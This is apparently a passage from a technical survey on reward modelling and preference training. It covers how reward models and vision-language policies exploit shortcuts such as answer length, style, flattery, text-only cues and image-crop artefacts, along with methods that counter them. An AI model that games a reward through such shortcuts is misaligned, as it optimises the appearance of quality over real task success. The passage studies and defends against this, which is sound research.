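| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome did better than the other two reward models, with about the same rate of refusing harmless requests. But choosing among more answers made the results more harmful with all three, so Crome's scores evidently still had some flaw that let harmful answers score well.

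### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, target a single shortcut, answer length. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write about 945,000 variants. Half of the variants keep an answer's meaning but match the length of the other answer in the pair. The other half keep the answer's length but have worse content.

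When a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, the researchers shorten A to the length of B in several different ways, without changing its meaning. If the preference usually flips, they conclude that length caused the original preference, and they train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer A to a worse answer of the same length. By this test, 47% of the pairs showed length bias. The final training set had 412,286 comparisons.

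The relabelling is risky because the new label comes from a change in the reward model's own preference, and no person confirms that B is better. If shortening A removed something useful, the preference should flip even without any length bias.

On pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing gives 50% on both tests, so training removed the model's preference for longer answers, but the model still had little ability to recognise the better answer. The model had only 3 billion parameters and was already weak before this training.

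A language model trained with the new reward nevertheless improved. Its average answer length fell from 2,048 to 1,118, while its win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 19.0% to 37.2% when adjusted for length and from 28.5% to 32.6% unadjusted. Short answers alone don't explain the length-adjusted gain, because training with ODIN, a method that scores length separately, produced similarly short answers but a length-adjusted win rate of only 12.2%. The improvement is hard to reconcile with the reward model's near-chance accuracy on RewardBench, which may be a poor guide to the reward model's usefulness here.

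### Rewrites as a measuring tool

A reward model that trains on edits can pick up the editor's habits. *DynaCF* avoids this by using rewrites only to decide how much each original pair should count. Simple rules produce the style-neutral rewrites, the current reward model scores them, and the pair receives the weight

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $s$ is the average change in the margin plus a penalty for every rewrite that reverses the preference. A pair whose margin moves by 0.4 on average, with no reversals, gets a weight of 0.6. A pair with $s$ of 0.9 or more keeps a weight of 0.1. Weighting by a text-only copy of the reward model works in a similar way, but measures reliance on text instead of style.

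This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on the easy comparisons stayed at about 91% and 90% respectively, so the models had not simply switched to preferring plain answers.

The timing of the weights turned out to be crucial.

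| When the weights are set, Qwen3-4B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 90.0% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Throughout training | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

Weights set before training did worse than no weights. The reward model has not learned any preferences at that point, so its response to a rewrite is a poor guide to the shortcuts it will later use. This also suggests a weakness in filters that rely on a separate baseline, as Crome's does, because the new model may develop different shortcuts from the baseline's during training.

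*HARVE* (2026) uses matched pairs to repair a trained reward model. It compares good answers with versions that exploit known weaknesses, finds the internal features that distinguish them, and changes the final scoring layer so that those features no longer affect the score. This needs only a small set of pairs and no further training.

PRISM, from *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025), measures features of each answer, such as length, variety of vocabulary and flattery, and penalises the reward model if its scores correlate with them. It uses no edited pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 87.8% on RewardBench and 71.0% on RM-Bench. The researchers report almost no remaining correlation with length, tone or flattery, yet the model scored 90.6% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and 46.9% on the hard ones, so style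 still misled it, perhaps through features that nobody had listed. The penalised features also include helpfulness, which most people would want a reward model to value.

### The evidence is the question and the model's memory

In all these methods, the question is the only evidence the reward model receives, with no document or image to check. RRM's borrowed answers and Crome's ties do train the model to use the question, but for facts it has to rely on what it learned before. For example, it can reject from memory the claim that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter, without learning how to compare a claim with a source. The benchmarks don't provide documents or images either, so the gains mostly show that the model is less influenced by style and judges safety and reasoning better.

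Without a source, errors in the original answers can also go unnoticed. The chosen answer in the global-warming example says that land reflects less sunlight after people clear a forest. The opposite is generally true, because forests are usually darker than cleared land. Gemini's edit for lower accuracy replaced this statement with another false one, that the land becomes "smoother", and the label still marks the original as the accurate version. If the question had included a reference text on land use, the checking model could at least have compared the answer with it. Developers could then also reverse the label by editing the reference text and keeping both answers, which would test whether the reward model uses the text.

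## One wrong detail in a caption: a reward model trained without human labels

Crome needed a language model to write and check every edit. If a photograph already has an accurate caption, a simple program can create a wrong answer by changing one word of it. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues used such edits to train a reward model that scores a human-written caption above an altered copy. No person or model labels the preferences, but people wrote the captions, and the researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose one setting of the model.

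### Five ways to damage a caption

The captions come from PixMo, a public collection of images with descriptions that average 150 words. The table shows how the program changes them in the 15,000 pairs used for most of the tests.

| Operation | What changes | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single substitution | one colour, number, size or spatial word | 50% | 100% |
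| Full substitution | every colour, number and spatial word | 15% | 100% |
| Splice | the last part, which now comes from another image's caption | 17% | 82% |
| Shuffle | the order of the sentences, about 30% of which disappear | 10% | 69% |
| Other image | everything: the caption belongs to another image | 8% | 110% |

About two thirds of the pairs are substitutions, and only these keep the original caption's length and style. A shuffled caption is shorter and less orderly, but its remaining sentences are still true, so the shuffled pairs teach the reward model more about order and completeness than about accuracy.

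The program builds 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one processor core. For a reward model that scores images, the researchers edited the prompt instead, for example changing a black motorcycle to a purple one. They then used an image generator to draw both versions from the same random seed. Drawing 1,212 pairs took about 5 GPU-hours.

### A linear scorer on a frozen model

The reward model is built on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, in four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL reads the image, the prompt and the caption, and each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. Li and colleagues average these lists over the caption's tokens at one intermediate layer, which gives a single list $h$. The score is a weighted sum of its entries:

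$$s = w^\top h$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ (2,048 of them in the smallest model) and leaves Qwen3-VL itself unchanged. The choice of layer matters a lot. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best layer beat the last one by 5.8 points. The researchers chose the layer using labelled data from Multimodal RewardBench.

Each training step works through groups of eight captions and compares every caption with all eight damaged copies:

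$$L = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \log\big(1+\exp(-\beta(s_i^+ - s_j^-))\big)$$

Here $s_i^+$ is the score of caption $i$ and $s_j^-$ is the score of damaged copy $j$, each scored with its own image, and $\beta = 0.1$ scales the margins. Only 8 of the 64 comparisons are between a caption and its own damaged copy, and the other 56 involve two different images. In principle, these 56 put the scores for different images on a common scale, which ordinary preference pairs can't do. But their captions differ in length and topic as well as in whether they are damaged.

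### The rejected captions determine the reward

Li and colleagues consider a scorer that could give any caption any score. They prove that its best score for a caption, given the 56 comparisons, depends on how much more common the caption is among the originals than among the damaged copies. The reward therefore measures how unlike a damaged copy a caption looks, so a different kind of damage produces a different reward.

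The original captions can contain some errors, which weaken the training signal without reversing it. Suppose 90% of the captions get some detail right and the edit always reverses that detail. The correct version is then preferred in 90% of comparisons between a caption and its own edited copy, and the best margin in its favour is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2.

A linear scorer can't reach this ideal. In the paper's analysis, its weights follow the average difference in $h$ between original and rejected captions, and pairs the scorer still gets wrong count for more. To test how much the choice of pairs matters, the researchers ranked their edits by how much each one lowered CLIP's estimate of the match between caption and image. They then trained one scorer on the top quarter and another on the bottom quarter, with 15,000 pairs each.

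| Scorer trained on | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench, made-up content | VL-RewardBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that CLIP notices most | 60.3% | 78.4% | 56.8% |
| Edits that CLIP notices least | 59.7% | 72.0% | 63.4% |

The two scorers nearly tie on the first benchmark but differ by more than 6 points, in opposite directions, on two parts of the second. It is less clear which property of the edits caused this. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of pairs the edit comes after that. The bottom quarter consists of such pairs, so the position of the edits may explain the difference.

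The researchers also trained a scorer whose rejected captions were written by Qwen3-VL for the same images. It was right on only 36.0% of Multimodal RewardBench, worse than guessing. It had apparently learned to tell human writing from machine writing. When choosing among 16 machine-written captions, it picked ones with made-up objects more often than a random choice would have.

### Edits against other kinds of pair

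Training works poorly when the only rejected answers are captions from other images. A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way was right on 99% of similar held-out pairs but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. The untrained model, which picks the answer it assigns the higher probability, scored 56.3%, and a model trained on the mixed edits scored 58.2%. These gaps are small, and length may explain part of them, because in the category most sensitive to length the model trained only on other images' captions scored 22.4% and the one trained on mixed edits scored 45.1%.

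The comparison with RLAIF-V, a public dataset of preference pairs based on AI feedback, is closer to a matched-budget control because every row of the table uses 15,000 pairs and the 2-billion-parameter model. The last column excludes test items that also appear in RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | Part trained | Own held-out pairs | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench | Without shared items |
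|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word edits | scorer | 82.0% | 57.4% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Mixed edits | scorer | 92% | 58.4% | 67.9% | not reported |
| RLAIF-V | scorer | 55.1% | 54.4% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | whole model | 63.7% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 72.7% |

With only the scorer trained, the edits lead RLAIF-V by about 2 to 5 points, depending on the benchmark and the kind of edit. On VL-RewardBench, the lead of the one-word edits grows to 7.5 points when the shared items are removed. But the captions are longer than RLAIF-V's answers, so the edits supplied more than twice as much text. The lead also disappears on Multimodal RewardBench when the whole model is trained on RLAIF-V. A linear scorer could hardly fit RLAIF-V, scoring only 55.1% on similar pairs. The edits seem to suit a small scorer especially well, which is useful when computing power is scarce, but this doesn't make them better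 data in general.

The number of words changed per caption had little effect on benchmark scores. Making three edits, or changing every editable word (13.6 on average), made the training pairs much easier but changed neither score by more than 0.8 points.

The largest scorer, built on the 32-billion-parameter model, reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On another benchmark, it scored 59.9%, while the same Qwen3-VL model scored 64.6% when the researchers asked it to judge the answers directly. The scorer takes less compute to run, but it doesn't capture all of the model's ability to judge answers.

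### Length still affects the score

One category of Multimodal RewardBench is meant to test for bias, but accuracy on it depended mostly on answer length. After training on the same kinds of edit, the 2-billion-parameter scorer was right on 99.8% of the category and the 8-billion-parameter scorer on 18.7%. The smaller model tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.57), while the larger one tended to give them higher scores (+0.44).

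Matched pairs alone can't prevent a length preference. If a caption and its copy have the same length, comparing them neither rewards nor penalises the preference. It then depends on the comparisons between different images and on how Qwen3-VL happens to encode length. Pairs that differ in length but deserve equal scores, like the ties in Crome, would discourage it directly.

### Training on the model's own errors

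Better benchmark scores did not make the scorers more useful for picking captions. The researchers had two Qwen3-VL models write 16 captions for each photograph and let a scorer choose one. They counted how many of the chosen captions mentioned an object that was not there, using a measure called CHAIR. Averaged over two sets of photographs and both models, this gives:

| Caption chosen by | Captions with a made-up object |
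|---|---|
| No selection, the model's default caption | 37.1% |
| Scorer trained on edits (8 billion parameters) | 39.7% |
| Scorer trained on the models' own errors (2 billion) | 32.1% |
| Perfect selection | 7.7% |

For the third row, Li and colleagues used automatic checks to mark the models' own outputs as right or wrong, then paired a right one with a wrong one for the same prompt. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% of which were answers to questions rather than captions. The scorer trained on these pairs reduced made-up objects by 5.1 points, and by 4.1 on a set of photographs left out of its training. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for a scorer of the same size trained on edits.

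The explanation fits the theory. The scorer trained on edits could tell a caption from its damaged copy at least 93% of the time, even for the models' own captions. But choosing among 16 captions means comparing different mistakes in different wordings, which its training didn't require. CHAIR is a lenient test of the new scorer, however, because the labels for the caption pairs also came from CHAIR, and a caption can score well by mentioning fewer objects.

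Results for generated images were similar. On 160 difficult prompts, a scorer trained on checked outputs picked a correct image 5.4 points more often than random choice, while one trained on caption edits did 6.5 points worse than random.

### Could the text alone reveal the edits?

Li and colleagues don't report a test with the image removed, so it is unclear how much of the 82% accuracy on one-word edits depends on the image. A long caption may mention two rings and then describe the left one and the right one, so changing "two" to "three" makes the caption contradict itself. Unusual colours could also reveal an edit, as could a sudden change of topic in a spliced caption.

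Tests of image-text matching have had this problem. In many of them, a model has to pick the true caption for an image over an edited one. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the edits were often absurd or ungrammatical. One edited caption reads "The grass is eating the horse." Two text-only models, one rating plausibility and the other grammar, beat 17 versions of CLIP on nearly all of the existing tests.

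Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write more natural edits and removed those that were still true of the image. They then selected examples so that, for both text-only models, every advantage for the true caption had a matching advantage for the edited caption elsewhere in the test. Both models fell to about 50%. The gains from training CLIP on edited captions also shrank:

| Further training of CLIP | Replaced words, older edits | Replaced words, SugarCrepe | Swapped words, older edits | Swapped words, SugarCrepe |
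|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions only | 77.1% | 84.8% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| With edits of the same type | 94.5% | 88.3% | 94.5% | 76.2% |

The gain for replaced words fell from 17 points to 3.5, and the gain for swapped words fell from 26 points to 5. Most of the apparent progress had come from recognising the edits. Li and colleagues' substitutions also follow simple rules, but their main benchmarks use answers from other sources, so recognising edits can't explain the gains on those benchmarks as easily.

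SugarCrepe itself has shortcuts. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model and tested it without images. It scored 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for CLIP. It was nearly perfect when the edit added something to the caption, but did worse than CLIP when the edit replaced an object. A grammar model used in the original filtering scored 52.7%, but another text-only model scored 79.5%, so filtering against particular models leaves cues that other models can use. They recommend taking true and false captions from the same source and matching several captions with several images at once, as in crossed pairs.

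Later work follows this advice only in part. *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data* (2025) has a language model write both the true and the false captions for its training data, so that signs of machine writing don't reveal which captions are false. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) balances its test against three text-only models, so another text-only model might still find a cue.

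### Edits that keep style and length

A language model can also write more natural edits for preference training. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to edit answers about images without seeing the images. The prompts depended on the type of question, so in an answer about how many planes there were, only the number changed. Generating 30,000 pairs cost about $300. People checked a sample of 500 edited answers and judged 97% of them to be wrong as intended.

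On average, the two answers in a VaPR pair differ by 6 inserted, deleted or replaced words and by 3 tokens in length. The differences are 30 words and 16 tokens in POVID, whose inserted errors revealed which answer was wrong, and 62 words and 15 tokens in RLAIF-V. Length is still a small cue in VaPR, because a clearly longer answer is usually the correct one. When the correct answer is longer, the average difference is 10 tokens, compared with only about one token when the wrong answer is longer.

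The attempt to add variety may have created another cue. To stop GPT-4o from using the same few colours, the researchers kept a list of recently overused ones and banned them. This pushes the edits towards rarer colours, such as turquoise as the main colour of a living room, and a text-only model could learn to score captions with such colours lower.

Wadhawan and colleagues used the pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the answering model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When trained on POVID's pairs, the model soon separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones perfectly. On VaPR's pairs, it improved more slowly and never separated them all correctly, as one would expect if the easy cues were weaker.

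NaturalBench penalises guessing by crossing photographs with questions. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters got 14.9% of the groups entirely right. With the same number of training steps, POVID's 17,000 pairs raised this to 15.3% and 10,000 VaPR pairs raised it to 17.4%. Training on all 30,000 VaPR pairs raised it to 18.2%, while training on the correct answers alone lowered it to 13.7%, so the gain came from the comparison with wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, a stronger model, improved only from 32.0% to 32.8%.

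### Rejecting harmless rewordings

If edits always make a caption false, the model may learn that any altered caption is wrong, even when the edits are natural. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this by adding a rewording with the same meaning to each item. For a picture of brown grass, a version of CLIP trained on edited captions gave "brown grass" 0.152, "blue grass" 0.143 and "chestnut grass" 0.134, so the correct rewording scored lower than the false caption.

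The table shows results for replaced words. In the last column, a model has to score both correct captions above the false one, which random guessing would do 33% of the time.

| Model | Original above false caption | Original and rewording above false caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| DAC-LLM, an earlier method that trains on edits | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| CLIP trained on false edits | 73.9% | 55.7% |
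| CLIP trained on false edits and rewordings | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| People | 97% | 97% |

DAC-LLM's 26-point lead over CLIP almost vanishes when the score includes rewordings. Adding rewordings to the training data helped by only 2.3 points, and only for the type of change trained on. A model trained on harmless changes of word order did not handle synonyms well, and vice versa. Developers would need to include every kind of rewording they expect the model to encounter in the training data. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) extends this kind of test by giving each SugarCrepe item a second correct caption in different words.

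More edits can also hurt when the image side of a model can't adapt. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) trained a text encoder while keeping the image encoder fixed. The more false captions the training included, the worse the model became at matching images and texts on every benchmark. According to the paper, the text encoder learned to separate "red car" from "blue car" in ways that the fixed image representation couldn't support. Li and colleagues also kept Qwen3-VL fixed, but their scorer uses caption representations that the model has already combined with the image, which may be why it avoided this problem.

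They also tested edits that keep a caption true. The untrained Qwen3-VL, judging by probability, preferred the original 91% of the time. The 2-billion-parameter scorer preferred it 51.2% of the time, so it did not simply penalise altered text. The 8-billion-parameter scorer preferred it only 29.1% of the time, so it usually favoured the altered version, though both were true. This is the paper's closest check for edit detection, but it can't replace a test without the image, because a false edit may leave traces in the text that a true one doesn't.

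## The same answer with a different image: mDPO and S-VCO

Preference pairs with edited answers, such as VaPR's, keep the image fixed and change the text. The reverse comparison keeps the answer and changes the image, so a model can't use the wording to tell which combination is better. Most experiments with this comparison use direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Wadhawan and colleagues used to train on VaPR's pairs.

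### A reward made of the model's own probabilities

In DPO, the model in training, called the policy, also supplies the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives an answer's reward from how much more probable the policy makes it than a reference model does. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training:

$$\rho(m,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}$$

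Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)$ is the policy's probability of answer $y$ given image $m$ and question $q$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability of the same answer, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor, usually 0.1. With that value, an answer twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model has a reward of about 0.07. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's scores.

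In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs from VLFeedback. When they removed every image from the training data, Bunny did about as well or slightly better on MMHal-Bench, a 96-question test for made-up content. This fits the earlier finding that the text alone predicts most of VLFeedback's labels. Adding more preference pairs didn't improve DPO with images.

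Some newer models avoid the crudest form of this problem. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced images with black ones and recorded whether nine open models still answered. Pixtral-12B answered in 72% of cases, while the Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% to 98%. But a black image is easy to notice, so refusing to answer doesn't show that a model checks the details of a real one. Hong and Quan also tried two DPO-based remedies, and both failed.

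### mDPO: the original image against an altered one

Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes. The chosen answer $y_c$ should have a higher reward with the original image $m$ than with an altered copy $m'$:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\rho(m,y_c)-\rho(m',y_c)\big)$$

If training changes the answer's probability by the same factor for both images, the margin is zero and the loss stays at 0.69, regardless of the answer's content. The policy can reduce this loss only by responding to the image.

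A second addition, the anchor, deals with a side effect of DPO. Because the loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, the policy can reduce it while making both answers less probable. For example, the margin grows if the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected one's falls to a sixth. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), this happens because the loss carries too little information about how probable answers should be overall. The anchor pushes the chosen answer's reward above a threshold $\delta$, which is zero by default:

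$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\rho(m,y_c)-\delta\big)$$

mDPO minimises the sum of these two losses and the ordinary DPO loss. The altered image is a random crop of the original. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the crop keeps or removes up to 20% of the image, but it also describes the crop as containing insufficient visual information, which suggests that it keeps only a small part.

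The table shows how each addition affects Bunny's results. MMHal-Bench scores run from 0 to 6, and the last column comes from Object HalBench, a test in which models describe images.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with made-up content | Descriptions with a made-up object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
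| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (all three) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison matters more than the anchor, but together they raise DPO's score by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. The anchor may stop the policy from making the answer less probable with both images to satisfy the image comparison.

About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from twelve questions with false premises about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Gains were smaller for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. After mDPO, 54% of its MMHal-Bench answers contained made-up content, compared with 65% after DPO and 57% before either. Bunny's descriptions also became less complete. On another test, AMBER, they covered 67.4% of the objects present, down from 74.1% after DPO, so some of the drop in made-up objects may come from mentioning fewer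 objects.

### Why a crop is a weak contrast

Comparing one answer across two images still allows the image-only shortcut. The policy can learn to recognise a crop and make every detailed answer less probable, without checking whether the answer fits the image. Its probabilities for each image must add up to one, but it can move probability to answers that don't appear in the training data. The data also has no correct answer for the crop, so training doesn't penalise this. And if the question is about something still visible in the crop, the answer remains correct and the label is wrong.

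Researchers disagree about which altered image works best. In Wang and colleagues' tests, crops did better than unrelated images, which left made-up objects in 40.7% of descriptions. *CHiP* (2025) got its best results by adding noise, and suggests that too little noise makes the label ambiguous. *PEA-DPO* (2026) found that erasing the content the answer depends on works better than cropping, rotating or masking random blocks, which leave much of it visible. All three results fit the idea that the altered image should resemble the original but clearly contradict the answer, which a real counterexample does better than a damaged copy.

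The same idea works for text evidence. *MCM-DPO* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write image descriptions for blind users. It adds a comparison in which a description should score higher with the text of its own social-media post than with text from a randomly chosen post. The two posts usually differ in topic, so this is another easy contrast.

### MVC: two images, each with its own answer

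In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced crops with pairs of images that differ in a visible detail. They first tested how well an existing vision-language model could predict the captions for 1,000 such pairs. The model predicted them best with no image and worst with the matching image, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that uses images well.

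Their dataset, MVC, draws on two collections with about 128,000 image pairs in total. The larger one, *CounterCurate* (2024), generates counterfactual images, for some of which GPT-4V first expands a short caption into a fuller description. The smaller one, *FineCops-Ref* (2024), repaints part of a real photograph. Wu and colleagues built MVC in three steps:

1. They measured the similarity of each pair with two image models. They kept pairs that SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, considers alike (similarity above 0.7) but DINOv2, a model trained only on images, considers different (below 0.5). The aim was to find real visual differences that vision-language models tend to miss.
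2. GPT-4o wrote a question that both captions could answer, such as a question about the hair colour of a woman sweeping the floor.
3. GPT-4o rewrote both captions as answers and kept the difference between them, so that one says the woman is blonde and the other says she has black hair.

This left 11,149 pairs. An object or attribute changes in 7,189 of them, a number in 919, and a position in 3,041. Pairs that swap left and right did not go through the filter.

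The DINOv2 filter probably removes many of the smallest edits, such as recolouring one small object, because they may barely change the image's DINOv2 features. *FineCops-Ref* had done the reverse, generating ten candidates for each edit and keeping the one closest to the original by DINOv2 similarity. The images in an MVC pair may therefore differ a good deal, even though the answers differ minimally in content.

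### A symmetric loss

S-VCO, the training method, compares each image with no image at all. Write $\rho(\varnothing,y)$ for the reward of an answer when the policy sees only the question. For image 1 with its answer $y_1$ and image 2 with its answer $y_2$, the first half of the loss is

$$L(1,y_1,2) = -\log\sigma\big(\rho(1,y_1)-\rho(\varnothing,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\rho(\varnothing,y_1)-\rho(2,y_1)\big)$$

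The matching image should make the answer more probable than no image does, and the contradicting image should make it less probable. The second half, $L(2,y_2,1)$, swaps the roles of the two images.

With only the first half of the loss, a policy could still solve every comparison by recognising generated or repainted images, and Miranda and colleagues' classifiers show that generated images can be easy to recognise. The full loss prevents this, as other crossed pairs do. A preference for one image, or for any image over none, helps in some of the four comparisons and hurts by the same amount in the others.

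Symmetry doesn't prevent the policy from matching generated images with unusual answers. A caption invented for a counterfactual image may describe a less likely scene, and GPT-4o's rewriting changes its style but not its content. *FineCops-Ref* discarded images that a detector rated as too unnatural, which removes only the most obvious traces of generation. Wu and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could pair images and answers from these traces and the unusualness of the answers.

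Removing the second half of the loss reduced the average gain over the untrained model from 8.6% to 6.0%. This fits the idea that symmetry blocks a shortcut, but the full loss also trains on twice as many combinations of image and answer, which could explain some of the difference.

### Results on hallucination, vision and general tests

The table shows results for two base models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, each with 7 billion parameters. CVBench and MMVP test visual perception, MM-Vet tests a range of skills, and ScienceQA tests mostly knowledge. The last column averages the relative changes on nine measures.

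| Model and training | Made-up content, MMHal-Bench | CVBench | MMVP | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untrained | 57% | 59.3 | 56.0 | 30.5 | 66.8 | |
| DPO on MVC | 53% | 63.2 | 55.0 | 33.5 | 66.1 | 7.5% |
| mDPO on MVC | 56% | 59.4 | 55.3 | 31.5 | 66.8 | 1.4% |
| S-VCO on MVC | 46% | 63.5 | 56.0 | 34.7 | 67.2 | 12.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, untrained | 46% | 67.6 | 69.0 | 41.0 | 74.8 | |
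| DPO on MVC | 38% | 68.8 | 71.3 | 41.5 | 73.8 | 4.7% |
| mDPO on MVC | 38% | 70.0 | 70.0 | 41.2 | 74.7 | 4.7% |
| S-VCO on MVC | 35% | 71.0 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 73.9 | 8.6% |

S-VCO matched or improved on the untrained models on every benchmark except ScienceQA, where the newer model lost 0.9 points. Removing the images from ScienceQA lowers scores by only about 4%. More than half of the newer model's 8.6% gain comes from two measures of its answers to the same 96 MMHal-Bench questions. The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average gain on these benchmarks, which makes all the gains look larger than they would on new tests. On LLaVA-1.5, mDPO used a tenth of the learning rate that the other methods used on MVC, which may be why it gained so little.

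The data seem to matter at least as much as the loss. Ordinary DPO changed the two models' scores by +0.8% and −0.1% when trained on 9,222 pairs from VLFeedback, and by +7.5% and +4.7% when trained on 10,909 pairs from MVC. This is close to a matched-budget control, although the texts in the two datasets also differ in length and style. Switching from DPO to S-VCO on the same MVC data added 4.6 and 3.9 points. Training the newer model only on correct combinations of image and answer, with no incorrect ones for comparison, lowered its average score by 2.0%.

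### Rewards without a common zero

Ordinary preference pairs compare two answers to the same image, so they don't determine how a reward model's scores should compare across images. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 0 with photograph 1, where A is right. With photograph 2, where A is wrong, it gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 2. Adding 5 to both scores for photograph 2 doesn't change the difference between them, but A now scores 5 with photograph 2 and only 2 with photograph 1. A preference pair that compares A with photograph 1 to A with photograph 2 rules this out.

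Such a shift matters when developers reject any answer below a fixed score or compare scores from different images, but not when they choose between answers to one photograph. If each photograph has its own correct answer, comparing A with B under both photographs is enough to make the model use the image, and comparing across images also puts the scores on a common scale. A crop has no answer of its own, so the comparison across images is then the only part of mDPO that directly rewards using the image.

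For DPO, this missing zero raises a theoretical problem. A reward $r$ that leads to a given policy equals $\rho$ plus a term that depends on the image and question:

$$r(m,y) = \rho(m,y) + \beta\log Z(m)$$

The normalising term $Z(m)$ sums over all possible answers, which takes too much computation. It cancels when both answers belong to one image but not when the images differ, and mDPO and S-VCO still leave it out. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) show that this changes how strongly each pair affects training. For example, if the two rewards $\rho$ are equal, the update has a weight of 0.5 without the term. If the term shifted the comparison by 1 towards the original image, the correct weight would be 0.27. The direction of the update stays the same.

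Whether this counts as an error depends on how we define the reward. The policy's probabilities add up to one for every image, so if $\rho$ is the reward, $Z(m)$ is always 1 and the term disappears. mDPO then assumes that preferences between images follow $\rho$. The derivation of DPO does not guarantee this, but comparing images this way could still provide a useful training signal.

### The two methods on equal data

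Liu and colleagues developed SymMPO, which avoids the problem by comparing two answers under each of two similar photographs and never comparing across photographs. It also keeps the ordinary DPO loss and the anchor, and encourages the two margins to be equal. They found the second photograph by CLIP similarity and had other models write the answers.

Liu and colleagues used each method to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the same 21,400 image-question pairs. On MMHal-Bench, 49.0% of answers had made-up content after DPO, 50.0% after mDPO and 42.7% after SymMPO. On Object HalBench, DPO did best, with made-up objects in 12.9% of descriptions, compared with 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. In Wang and colleagues' tests, mDPO had clearly beaten DPO on that benchmark. Liu and colleagues blame the automatic captions behind their training answers, because the captions often miss fine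 details. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO learned from answers based on the same captions.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) include S-VCO in a broader comparison in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. They used SymMPO's questions with two kinds of second image. A generator drew 21,400 from scratch, and an image editor made 19,453 by changing one detail of the original. The edited images look much more like the originals, with an average CLIP similarity of 95 out of 100, compared with 73 for the generated ones. Each edit took 14 seconds on one GPU, so the roughly 21,400 attempts would need about 83 GPU-hours, plus calls to another model to plan and check the edits. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks.

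| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, generated | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
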